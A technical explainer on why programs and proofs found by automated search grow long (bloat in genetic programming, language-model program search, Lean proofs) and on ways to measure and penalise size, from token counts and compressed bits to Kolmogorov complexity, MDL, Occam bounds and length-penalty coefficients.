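# Scoring simplicity as well as correctness in machine-found programs and proofs

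## Why programs and proofs found by search grow long

In program search and automated theorem proving, a machine generates candidate programs or proofs, tests each one automatically and keeps those that do well. The test, or verifier, might be a suite of test cases, a function that measures performance, or a proof checker. The search ranks candidates by a score, which in most systems reflects only correctness or performance, and the results are often much longer than they need to be. A designer who wants short, readable output has to include simplicity in the score or simplify the results afterwards. Both are easier with some idea of why the results grow long.

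### The propose-and-verify loop

The system proposes a candidate, runs the verifier on it, turns the result into a score, selects candidates to build on in the next round, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Suppose the task is to write an expression that doubles a number, and the verifier checks that 0 gives 0, 3 gives 6 and 10 gives 20. The expression `x + x` passes all three tests. So does `(x + x) + (x - x) * (7 * x + 4)`, because `x - x` is always zero, so the part after the second plus sign adds nothing. The syntax tree (the tree of operators and operands that a compiler builds from the text) has 3 nodes for the short version and 13 for the long one. Both candidates score 3 out of 3, so if the selection step needs one parent for the next round, it is equally likely to pick either. Nothing in the loop stops a later edit from making the long version even longer.

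Genetic programming runs this loop on a population of programs, usually represented as syntax trees. In each generation, the system picks parents, favoring those with high scores (called fitness), and makes children from them. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a new random one. Subtree crossover replaces a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree from another. Both operators choose subtrees without regard to what the code in them does.

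In language-model program search, a large language model edits the programs instead. The system gives the model one or more earlier programs, usually with their scores, asks for a better version, and runs the reply through the verifier. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) credits FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with establishing this pattern. The edits are no longer blind, since the model can read the code before changing it, but selection works much as before.

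Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people and machines write mathematical proofs. A Lean proof consists largely of tactics, commands that transform the current goal step by step until nothing remains to prove. The checker either accepts or rejects the proof, so the natural score is 1 or 0. Every valid proof of a theorem therefore gets the same score, even if it establishes six intermediate facts and uses only two of them.

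### Theories of bloat

In the early 1990s, researchers in genetic programming noticed that the average size of their programs would change little for some generations, then climb rapidly while scores stayed roughly the same. They call growth in program size without a matching gain in score "bloat". When a run begins with tiny random programs, the growth they need before they can solve anything doesn't count as bloat.

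There are several explanations, and Kubalík, in *Genetic Programming & Bloat*, a set of lecture notes that reviews them, finds no single theory that unifies the field. One identity constrains them all, though. If crossover treats both parents alike, the expected change in mean program size from one generation to the next is

$$E[\mu(t+1) - \mu(t)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \,\bigl(p(\ell,t) - \Phi(\ell,t)\bigr)$$

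where $\mu$ is the mean size, $\Phi(\ell,t)$ is the share of the population that has size $\ell$, and $p(\ell,t)$ is the probability that selection picks a program of that size. Crossover moves code around without creating any, so on average its effect on the mean cancels. The mean can rise only if selection picks long programs more often than their numbers warrant. The puzzle is why that should happen under a score that ignores size.

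One early answer is that dead code, which has no effect on the result, protects live code. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) reports that Walter Tackett credited this idea to Andrew Singleton. The field calls dead code introns, after the non-coding stretches of a gene. In the 13-node expression above, 5 nodes sit inside `7 * x + 4`. A random cut lands there 5 times in 13, about 38%, and the zero in front cancels whatever crossover puts in its place. If the dead part grows to 25 nodes, the whole expression has 33 and the chance of a harmless cut rises to 76%. Most random changes to a working program damage it, so a child that merely equals its parent beats most of its siblings. Programs with more dead code have more such children, so dead code spreads even though it never improves a score.

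*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that shielding live code from damage also makes it harder to improve, because the cuts that could break it are the same ones that could make it better. But *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an earlier observation that pruning the introns in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse. If that holds generally, some dead code helps the search even though it does nothing in the program, and deleting it too eagerly may lower the score.

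Removal bias, a related idea, concerns the sizes of the pieces that crossover exchanges. For a child to keep its parent's score, the cut usually has to fall inside dead code. In the example, such a cut can remove at most the 5 nodes of dead code, but the piece inserted from the other parent can be larger. If 25 nodes replace those 5, the child has 33 nodes and the same score. Dead code also tends to sit low in the tree, where subtrees are small. So among children that keep their parent's score, the average insertion is larger than the average removal, and the programs in the population grow.

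The crossover bias theory explains growth without relying on dead code. If two parents have 10 nodes each and crossover swaps a 9-node subtree of one for a single node of the other, the children have 2 and 18 nodes. Their mean is still 10, but a 2-node program can solve hardly any problem of interest, so selection discards it and the 18-node program survives. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* summarises a 2007 model by Dignum and Poli that generalises this example. In the model, repeated subtree crossover without selection drives a population towards a great many very short programs and a few long ones. With selection and a minimum size below which no program does well, the mean size rises in every generation because selection keeps removing the very short programs that crossover produces.

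The simplest argument is about counting. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* observes that any given behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, since more dead code can always be added. For example, `x + x` has 3 nodes, and several 5-node programs have the same behaviour, including `x + x + 0`, `0 + x + x` and `x * 1 + x`. Beyond a certain size, the fraction of programs with a given behaviour becomes roughly constant, while the total number of programs grows exponentially with length. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore drift towards long ones, because most of them are long.

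Two experiments from 1998 help to separate these explanations, both on a standard test problem in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. *Fitness Causes Bloat* used mutation, compared runs with and without selection on fitness, and traced the growth to selection. In the other, William Langdon removed crossover and tried several kinds of search with two kinds of mutation. Ordinary mutation, with no bias in length, produced bloat. A mutation operator that kept length neutral stopped bloat in hill climbing and simulated annealing, which work on one program at a time, but not in a population. He concluded that bloat has two separate causes. Operators without a length bias sample larger trees because there are more of them, and competition within a population favours longer programs because they usually reproduce more accurately. The first cause is the counting argument,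 the second is close to the shielding argument, and neither requires crossover.

Bloat can stay limited even when the search ignores program size. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analysed a very simple algorithm that mutates a single program, represented as a tree, on two artificial problems named ORDER and MAJORITY. The tree stayed within polylogarithmic factors (powers of the logarithm of the problem size) of the size needed. The paper still recommends some form of bloat control for anyone who wants small final solutions.

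### When a language model makes the edits

Crossover bias should mostly disappear when a language model combines the programs, because the bias depends on swapping random subtrees. The model writes a new program instead, and there is no particular reason for that program to be longer by the same amount that a sibling is shorter. Removal bias in its strict form depends on random cuts, so it disappears too. Shielding probably weakens, because a model that reads the program can edit the line that matters, and dead code no longer absorbs edits just because there is a lot of it.

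The counting argument is harder to judge. There are still more long programs than short ones for any behaviour, and a score that ignores size still gives them all the same score. But the argument also assumes that edits move fairly freely among programs, and a language model's edits seem not to. In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), language models mutated small programs for a grid-world agent 300 times in a row, with every valid result accepted, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Classical subtree mutation showed no comparable convergence. The study counted distinct programs and structures in a toy language with only a handful of primitives, so it did not measure bloat. But it suggests that blind diffusion into a vast space of long programs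 is a poor description of how language models edit programs.

When a language model writes the programs, its own habits may make them longer. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) examined the code that language-model search frameworks produced on three optimisation benchmarks, including bin packing and the travelling salesperson problem. The models tended to write more complex code with repeated prompting, and the added complexity sometimes hurt performance. Setting a length limit in the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because models do not always follow it. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), a system that evolves selection rules for symbolic regression (the search for formulas that fit data), therefore sets a limit in the prompt and also selects for shorter code.

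The search loop itself probably also favors growth, though this is an inference that no one has measured here. Adding a fallback branch or an extra refinement phase to a working program is usually safe, while deleting one is risky. If the score has no size term, a deletion raises it only by improving performance, so a model that has learned to seek higher scores will tend to leave unneeded code in place.

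### Program size in 121 recorded runs

EvoTrace, a data set that Pelleriti and colleagues published in May 2026, is the best direct record of program size in language-model search. It holds 121 runs of 100 iterations each, from four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Of the 16 tasks, 6 are mathematical constructions in Python, such as packing circles, and 10 are C++ problems from a programming contest. The runs produced 10,672 different programs.

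On the mathematics tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest tasks, both ratios stayed near 1.0. The paper's plot of program size includes 59 mathematics runs, but its data set table lists 65, so the exact split between mathematics and contest runs is unclear. The contest runs began with large programs and refined them in place, which may fully explain the difference in growth. Fifty new lines also barely change the ratio when a program is already large.

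An increase of a third in line count is modest compared with the runaway growth of classical genetic programming. One likely reason is that these lineages are short. The chain of parents from the final best program back to the starting one had a median depth of 6 on mathematics and 4 on the contest problems, so most of the budget went into branches that did not lead to the final program. Drift takes many generations to accumulate, so longer runs might produce more growth.

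The size curves alone can't show whether the 1.33 is bloat, because the scores were rising too and some of the extra lines presumably contributed. The direct test would be to delete the added lines and score the program again. Short of that, the data set offers some hints. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematics runs, left their structure alone, and tuned only their numeric constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the result with the final best score of the whole run, the tuned mid-run program matched or beat it. On those targets, the structure the search added later was mostly unnecessary for the score it reached. In a run on the Heilbronn triangle problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible), one edit removed an entire final optimisation phase and the score went up. The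 same edit changed several constants, so the gain can't be attributed to the deletion alone.

The study's most quoted number is a measure of churn. In a typical run, roughly 30% of the added lines were byte-for-byte identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In one case, a cooling rate of 0.99992 was replaced by 0.99988, restored within five iterations, then removed and restored again. The share of such lines rose during the run in 118 of 121 cases. The 30% may somewhat overstate exact repeats, since an appendix to the paper describes the same rate as also covering lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Deleting a line and later restoring it returns the program to its earlier size, so the 30% is evidence of wasted effort but is almost no help in judging whether the final program contains unnecessary code.

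### The same problem in proofs

The evidence of excess length is clearer for proofs. Seed-Prover, a language-model prover, solved Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a Lean proof of 4,357 lines. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *ProofOptimizer* that this proof has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. They attribute the length to reinforcement learning that rewards such provers only for correctness. The resulting proofs are full of redundant steps, or use heavy automation where a simple step would do.

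Some of that factor of 16 comes from formality, because Lean requires steps that a human reader would accept without seeing them written out. A fairer sign of excess is how much of a proof can be removed while keeping it valid. *ProofOptimizer*'s model, trained to shorten Lean proofs, shortened three of Seed-Prover's four proofs from that Olympiad by more than half. Theories based on crossover don't apply here. A reward that is the same for every valid proof, together with the enormous number of long valid proofs, seems to be enough to explain the excess length.

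### What the length costs

Long programs and proofs are most obviously a problem for readers. People often run these searches hoping to learn something from the answer, but a proof of four thousand lines can establish that a theorem is true without helping a mathematician understand why.

Large programs also tend to run more slowly and take more memory, which slows the search because it has to evaluate every candidate. Kubalík adds that they can generalise poorly to inputs outside the tests. When a language model is part of the search, longer programs also use more prompt tokens, because the parent program goes into the prompt. In EvoTrace, the contest runs, which had large starting programs, used about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens as the mathematics runs. Long proofs can take longer to check, and they are checked again every time someone rebuilds a library that contains them. When Gu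 and colleagues shortened a set of machine-written proofs, 28% of them then checked at least 1.5 times as fast.

Finally, machine-written proofs often become training data for the next prover, which may learn less from convoluted ones. In a preliminary test, Gu and colleagues trained the same base model once on shortened proofs and once on the originals, and the shortened set gave 2% better performance on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. The gain is small and comes from a single comparison, but the two sets of proofs would have received the same score on correctness alone.

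## Choosing a measure of size

Any scheme that rewards small output needs a measure of size, and the right measure depends on which problem caused by length the designer wants to reduce. Given a four-thousand-line proof, a mathematician wants it to be easier to follow, while a maintainer who rechecks it every night wants the check to run faster.

Size is a poor substitute for measuring speed directly. The Python expressions `sum(range(n + 1))` and `n * (n + 1) // 2` both add up the whole numbers to n, and both consist of 9 language tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets). When n is one billion, the first adds a billion numbers and the second does three operations. Similarly, a short proof can take a lot of work to check, because one short tactic can start a long automatic search. Heartbeats, Lean's own count of the work it does, therefore track the work of checking better than any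 measure of the text.

A designer who wants good performance on unseen cases can often hold some cases back and score candidates on them. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* with programs that a language model proposed. They kept the program with the lowest error on held-out examples, without scoring length, and often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. For this goal, size becomes useful when there are too few examples to hold any back, or when the designer wants a guarantee.

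No automatic check measures readability directly, so size has to act as a proxy. The details of how size is counted matter most for readability.

### Characters, lines, tokens and tree nodes

Characters are the easiest thing to count because counting them doesn't require a parser. But comments and descriptive names raise the count, even though they usually help a reader, while a dense line of nested operators adds very little to it.

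Line counts depend on layout and on conventions that differ between studies. *Refactoring Programs Using Large Language Models with Few-Shot Examples* (2023) included blank lines and comments to record when the model added or removed them. *Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025) left out both, along with lines that hold only a brace, because they inflate the count. Each choice suits its study, but their counts are not comparable. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) makes the count less arbitrary by running a standard formatter first. Even then, a line that assigns zero to a variable counts as much as a line with three nested function calls.

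A token count ignores layout and comments, and treats each name as one unit, however long it is. *Parsimony Principles for Software Components and Metalanguages* (2007) uses tokens rather than bits because counting bits would have favoured cryptic, terse code. However, a token count doesn't distinguish a misleading name from a good one. The tokens here are the compiler's. A language model's tokenizer may split a long name into several pieces, so a count from a model's usage log can change when variables are renamed.

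Counting syntax-tree nodes also leaves out most punctuation, so `(x + x)` is the same size as `x + x`. The count depends on the parser. For example, `x + x` has 3 nodes in the simple trees of genetic programming but 4 in Python's own, which has separate nodes for the operation and its operator. A node count also ignores arrangement, so a deeply nested expression with thirty nodes is the same size as ten flat statements with thirty nodes in total.

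Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so unlike these counts it responds specifically to branching, which often makes code hard to follow. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* averages it with source lines, cognitive complexity (meant to reflect how hard code is for people to understand) and Halstead volume (roughly, the number of tokens weighted by how many different ones there are). It compares each solution with an expert reference that uses the library idiomatically, so a solution twice the reference's size on all four metrics scores 0.5. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to the quirks of one metric, but it hides which metric changed.

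### One function written three ways

Here is a function that averages a list of numbers, in plain form:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

With shortened names:

```python
def f(x):
    return sum(x) / len(x)
```

And with its logic moved into a call to Python's standard library:

```python
from statistics import mean
def average(numbers):
    return mean(numbers)
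```

All three return the same value for any non-empty list of whole numbers. The character counts below include spaces but not line breaks. The token counts exclude line breaks and indentation. The node counts come from Python's parser and exclude its markers for reading and writing variables.

| Version | Characters | Lines | Tokens | Syntax-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
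| Short names | 35 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Library call | 72 | 3 | 15 | 10 |

The library version has the most characters and lines but the fewest tokens and nodes. The version with short names has by far the fewest characters, though most readers would probably like it least, and it equals the plain version on every other measure.

The import line accounts for much of this. If the file already imports `mean` for another function, the library version falls to 45 characters, 2 lines, 11 tokens and 8 nodes, and the plain version is no longer smaller on any measure. If the designer counts the library's code too, the library version becomes by far the largest, because Python's `mean` does exact arithmetic on fractions and needs many more lines than a single division. So the designer has to decide which code belongs to the program as well as what to count. Counting a library call as one token makes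 sense if readers already know the library, but it makes less sense if the search has just written the library, because readers have to read that code too.

### Bits instead of counts

Compressed size is the length of the text after a compression program has been run on it. General-purpose compressors add a fixed overhead, which matters for something as short as the functions above. Repetition also adds almost nothing to compressed size. Ten copies of the same loop compress to little more than one, although a programmer who finds a mistake in the loop has to correct it ten times.

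A language model can serve as a stronger compressor. If the model gives a text probability $p$, an ideal encoding of it needs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predictable code takes fewer bits than surprising code. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to rank ways of rewriting several Python programs around a shared library. The system samples eight rewrites of each small group of programs, discards those that pass fewer tests than the originals, and keeps the one with the fewest bits. On ten collections of competition programs, the rewritten code had 53% of the original bits and 66% of the original tokens. Choosing by bits also reduced tokens and cyclomatic complexity, but choosing by tokens or by complexity did not reliably reduce bits.

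They also asked four people to choose between two rewrites of each of 19 sets of problems. Bits agreed best with the choices, and tokens did reasonably well. This is weak evidence because the judges were the paper's authors, although they did not know the scores, and because the pairs included the rewrites with the most and fewest bits, which gave that measure its clearest contrasts.

The number of bits a language model needs to encode a proof may largely reflect how conventional the proof is rather than how simple it is. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, trained a small language model on mathlib, the main human-written library of Lean mathematics, and used it to encode OpenAI's library of machine-written proofs. Those proofs took 7.00 bits per token, compared with 5.15 for mathlib text that the model had not seen, and names accounted for 76% of the gap. Human research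 projects took 6.67 bits per token, but the parts written for later inclusion in mathlib took 5.15, the same as the unseen mathlib text. Aryal concludes that the model measures how closely a text follows mathlib's conventions, which is useful to someone who wants to contribute to mathlib.

### The size of a proof

A Lean proof exists as source text and as a proof term, and the two can differ enormously in size. The source text contains tactics, which Lean runs to build the proof term, the complete derivation that its small trusted kernel checks. A designer can measure size by counting tactics or tokens in the text, or nodes in the term.

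Counting tactics gives the same weight to a trivial step as to one that runs a large automatic search. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four machine-written Lean libraries with three human-written ones and found that the difference in proof size depended on the measure. Median proofs were 22 to 49 source tokens long in the machine-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The two groups overlapped when measured in tactic steps, with 6.8 to 15.8 steps per declaration in the machine-written libraries and 4.6 to 8.5 in the human-written ones. Much of the difference was in intermediate claims stated inside a proof, which numbered 12 to 21 per hundred tactic steps in the machine-written libraries and 6 to 8 in the human-written ones.

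The number of intermediate claims is a flawed measure of size because it gives a one-line claim that feeds an automatic tactic the same weight as a substantial one. The number also depends on what the proofs are for. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 such claims per theorem, which is within the range of the machine-written libraries, while its main library has 0.21.

Proof term size has the opposite bias to tactic counts. The tactic `omega`, which settles statements of integer arithmetic, takes one word to call in the source but writes a whole certificate into the term. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proof terms and 9% in mathlib's, and Aryal attributes most of the extra length of OpenAI's terms to heavier use of automation. Minimising term size will therefore push the search away from automation, even where one familiar tactic would spare the reader a page of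 arithmetic.

Minimising the term also works against named intermediate claims. Suppose a claim has a proof of $s$ nodes and the rest of the argument uses it $u$ times. Writing the proof out at each use costs $(u-1)s$ extra nodes, while naming the claim costs about $u+1$, so naming it saves space only when

$$(u-1)\,s > u+1.$$

An intermediate claim with a 10-node proof makes the whole proof smaller if it is used at least twice. A claim used only once never does, however much it helps the reader. A search for the smallest term would therefore remove all single-use claims, which make up 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib's proofs. Machine-written proofs do seem to overuse such claims, though. Among proofs of at least 10 steps, 40% of OpenAI's are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

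Even "nodes in the term" is ambiguous, because a term can contain the same subproof many times. Mathlib has a proof that the Cartan matrix of $E_8$, an 8-by-8 matrix, has determinant 1. Aryal counts 561,653 nodes in it, but only 8,156 if each repeated subproof counts once.

Full expansion measures a proof's length after replacing every lemma and definition with its own contents, down to the primitives of the language. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated this for all of mathlib in *Compression is all you need*. One entry of 7 tokens expands to about $10^{48}$ primitives. Written length hardly changes with an entry's depth in the library (medians are roughly 50 to 120 tokens), while expanded length about doubles with each layer of definitions. Expanded length is close to useless for ranking two proofs of the same theorem, because a proof that cites a deep theorem in one line would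 usually count as longer than one that works everything out from the basics. Source tokens are a more sensible default for readability, and Gu and colleagues use them for *ProofOptimizer*.

### The shortest possible program

Every measure so far gives the size of one particular text. A more ambitious idea is to ask how short any program with the same output could be. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

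$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where $U$ is a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The string "abababababababab" has lower complexity than a string of random letters of similar length, because "print ab eight times" describes it.

In *FunSearch*, a talk about the program-search system of that name, Romera-Paredes (2024) used this idea to explain why searching over programs works so well. He hypothesized that the problems people care about have structured solutions, which short programs can describe. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. Listing those points takes 4,096 coordinates, while a program can construct them from a rule. But a program can also print the list, so searching over programs doesn't by itself guarantee a concise program.

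The definition depends on the language $U$, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Attaching this interpreter to the front of any $V$ program turns it into a $U$ program, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so the constant is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on $x$.

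The constant hardly matters for an object whose shortest description runs to a billion bits, but it can be far larger than the programs in this kind of search. The plain averaging function has 59 characters, or 472 bits at 8 bits each. An interpreter of 20,000 characters would take 160,000 bits, and a guarantee that two sizes agree to within 160,000 bits doesn't help compare programs of a few hundred bits. For any particular program, someone could even design a universal language in which it is one symbol long. So at this scale a designer has no language-independent size to approximate, and the measured size depends on the choice of language and library.

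Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Suppose some program could compute $K_U$. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the extended program is 50,000 bits long, then 50,000 bits are enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction. A longer program leads to the same contradiction if the threshold is high enough. The length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper limit on the complexity of $x$. Showing that the limit is exact would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which.

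With a finite set of tests and a time limit on each run, the shortest passing program becomes computable, by trying all programs in order of length. But there are usually too many to try in practice. Singhal and colleagues calculate that an alphabet of 128 characters gives about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ strings of just 10 characters.

### Size and error in the same unit

Minimum description length, or MDL, replaces the uncomputable shortest program with a computable code that the designer picks. As *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) sets it out, the best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

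$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. For a program, the second term is the cost of listing its errors.

Suppose a program has to label 1,000 examples yes or no. Anyone who has the program and knows which of its labels are wrong can recover the correct ones. Pointing to one example out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so each error adds about 10 bits to the total description. If the code for programs uses 6 bits per token, one error adds as much length as about 1.7 tokens. A change that adds 4 tokens and fixes three errors shortens the description, since it adds 24 bits and removes about 30. A special case such as `if x == 7: return 1` has 7 tokens and takes 42 bits, so adding it to fix a single error lengthens the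 description. MDL therefore discourages memorising exceptions one at a time, and the designer does not have to pick a penalty coefficient.

The exchange rate between size and errors still depends on the codes. At 12 bits per token, size would count twice as much relative to errors, and the 4-token change would no longer be worth making. A more efficient code for errors specifies the whole set of wrong examples at once, and the rate then changes as errors accumulate. The first error in 1,000 examples adds about 10 bits, while the hundredth adds about 3.2. With MDL, the designer still makes an arbitrary choice, but of two codes instead of a coefficient. This is an improvement mainly when the designer has some independent reason for choosing those codes.

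MDL also requires errors that can be listed. A valid proof has none, so the second term is zero and MDL selects the shortest proof in the chosen code. For a program that packs circles into a square, the score is a total of radii, and MDL has no way to convert a slightly larger total into bits. Kovačič and colleagues use the name MDL for a rule that doesn't convert errors into bits either. Its bits measure only size, and a rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original gets an infinite penalty.

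### What a short program guarantees on new cases

Learning theory provides a reason to count bits when the aim is performance on unseen cases. Suppose a program gives the right answer on all $m$ examples and takes $L$ bits in a prefix-free code, meaning a code in which no program's codeword is the beginning of another's. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, its error rate on new cases is at most

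$$\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

This is a form of the Occam bound. A program with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The search could return any program, so the guarantee has to cover them all at once. Each program gets a share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$ of the total allowed chance of failure, where $L$ is the program's length. In a prefix-free code, the values of $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equal to a program's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

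An end marker is enough to make a code prefix-free. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a toy language with five instructions and a halt symbol, where a three-instruction program takes 11 bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that adding $2\log_2 L + 1$ bits to each $L$-bit program makes any code prefix-free, which is about 18 extra bits for a 400-bit program.

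With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a 400-bit program has an error rate of at most 0.28. For a 4,000-bit program the formula gives 2.78, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. Lowering that bound to 0.28 would take nearly 10,000 examples. Because the bound covers every program in the language, it holds however many candidates the search tried. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new cases, which is usually not true of a test suite that an engineer wrote by hand to cover awkward inputs.

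The designer also has to fix the code before seeing the examples. Otherwise the designer could wait for the search to finish, give the winner a 1-bit codeword and claim an error rate below 0.4%. The same problem arises if a language model supplies the code and its training data included the examples.

A valid code can still give different bounds for two functions that behave identically. At 8 bits per character, counting a line break and an end marker, the plain averaging function takes 488 bits and the version with short names takes 296. If both fit 1,000 examples, the bounds are 0.34 and 0.21. Both bounds are true, and the lower one applies to either version.

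By the same reasoning, a weak bound is not evidence against a long program. Adding 3,600 bits of dead code to a 400-bit program leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the bound computed from its length useless. The formula gives an upper bound on error but no lower bound for long programs. Langford (2005) proved that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information, but such information is often available, most obviously from a held-out test set.

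Experiments give mixed evidence on whether preferring short programs helps in practice. *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2016) gave each program a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length, and its system learned to sort and reverse lists from 5 to 11 examples. The training lists had at most 3 elements, and the learned programs worked on lists of up to 14. But in text editing with a single example, the shortest program that fitted was often wrong. If the only example turns "1/21/2001" into "01", the intended rule might be to take the last two characters, or to print "01" whatever the input. Offering the user several likely answers succeeded more often than relying on the shortest program, though several guesses are naturally more likely than one to include the right answer.

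## Subtracting a length penalty from the score

The most direct way to make size count is to charge for it. The search ranks each candidate $x$ by

$$f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the original score, $\ell(x)$ is the size in whatever measure the designer has picked, and $c$ is the penalty coefficient. LEAP's *Parsimony Pressure*, a documentation page for a Python library of evolutionary algorithms, calls this a "genome tax" and credits John Koza with popularising it in 1992.

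The coefficient $c$ is the drop in score that saving one unit of size makes up for. If the score is the number of tests passed and $c$ is 0.05 per node, a program has to pass one more test to offset every 20 nodes it adds.

### What different prices select

Suppose a program has to pass 100 tests, and the search has found three candidates. A has 40 nodes and passes 90 tests, while B has 200 nodes and passes 92. T is a single node that always returns the same constant, so it passes the 30 tests that expect that constant.

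| Coefficient $c$ | A (90 tests, 40 nodes) | B (92 tests, 200 nodes) | T (30 tests, 1 node) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 29.99 | B |
| 0.05 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 29.95 | A |
| 0.5 | 70.0 | −8.0 | 29.5 | A |
| 2 | 10.0 | −308.0 | 28.0 | T |

B has 160 more nodes than A and passes 2 more tests, so B scores higher than A only if the penalty per node is below 2/160, or 0.0125. A has 39 more nodes than T and passes 60 more tests, so T scores higher than A only if the penalty exceeds 60/39, or about 1.54. A wins between these limits, and because the upper one is more than a hundred times the lower, the coefficient seems easy to choose.

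Choosing $c$ is harder earlier in the run. Before the search finds A, its best program might be T, and the next step up might be a program U that passes 35 tests with 25 nodes. U has 24 more nodes than T and passes 5 more tests, so it beats T only if $c$ is below about 0.21. At $c = 0.5$, T scores 29.5 and U scores 22.5, so selection favours the constant over the first non-trivial program. A would score 70 at the same $c$, but if the only route to A runs through U, the search may never find A.

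A designer can also use comparisons like these to set the coefficient. Someone who prefers A to B and wants U to survive against T needs a value between 0.0125 and 0.21, such as 0.05. This method requires example programs from both early and late in a run, and the resulting range applies only to that problem. Some programs that are sensible compromises between score and size can't win at any coefficient, so tuning can't recover them.

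### Rescaling changes the price

The coefficient $c$ is measured in tests per node, so changing either unit changes what a given value of $c$ means. Suppose someone changes the score from the number of tests passed to the fraction passed, but leaves $c$ at 0.05. A now scores 0.90 − 2 = −1.10, while T scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The search used to pick A, but now it picks the constant T.

A larger test suite has the opposite effect. With 1,000 tests and the same pass rates, A scores 900 − 2 and B scores 920 − 10, so B ranks higher. Measuring size in characters instead of nodes, with the same coefficient, increases the penalty because a node of ordinary code takes several characters. A designer can avoid some of these unintended changes by writing the coefficient as a ratio, such as "one percentage point of tests per 20 nodes", and having the program convert it.

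Nonlinear rescaling is harder to spot. Some systems turn an error $e$ into a score of $1/(1+e)$, so that higher is better. Reducing the error from 1 to 0 then raises the score by 0.5, while reducing it from 10 to 9 raises it by about 0.009. With a fixed penalty per node, the first improvement can offset the penalty for 55 times as many nodes as the second, even though both reduce the error by 1.

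The search also needs to keep the original score, because the penalised one can't show that a problem is solved. At $c = 0.05$, a program that passes all 100 tests with 60 nodes has a penalised score of 97, and a loop that runs until the penalised score reaches 100 will never stop.

### Why some populations collapse

If the coefficient is too low, programs still bloat, and if it is too high, the population converges on tiny programs that do almost nothing. Between those extremes, a penalty does limit growth. *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) compared a penalty on longer programs with the removal of non-functional code, and only the penalty appeared to bound program size. With the non-functional code removed, most of the growth came from code that never ran but would have affected the result if it had, such as the body of a branch whose condition is never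 true. A length penalty applies to every kind of useless code, so there is no need to identify each one.

A length penalty often lowers average performance. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure*, traced the poor averages to "failed" populations, whose results hid those of the populations in which the penalty worked. Suppose that seven of ten runs with a penalty reach 95 tests and the other three collapse to the constant that passes 30, for an average of 75.5. If ten runs without a penalty all reach 90, the penalty looks harmful on average, although seven of the ten runs did better with it. A designer who can do several runs should therefore look at them individually and restart the ones that collapse.

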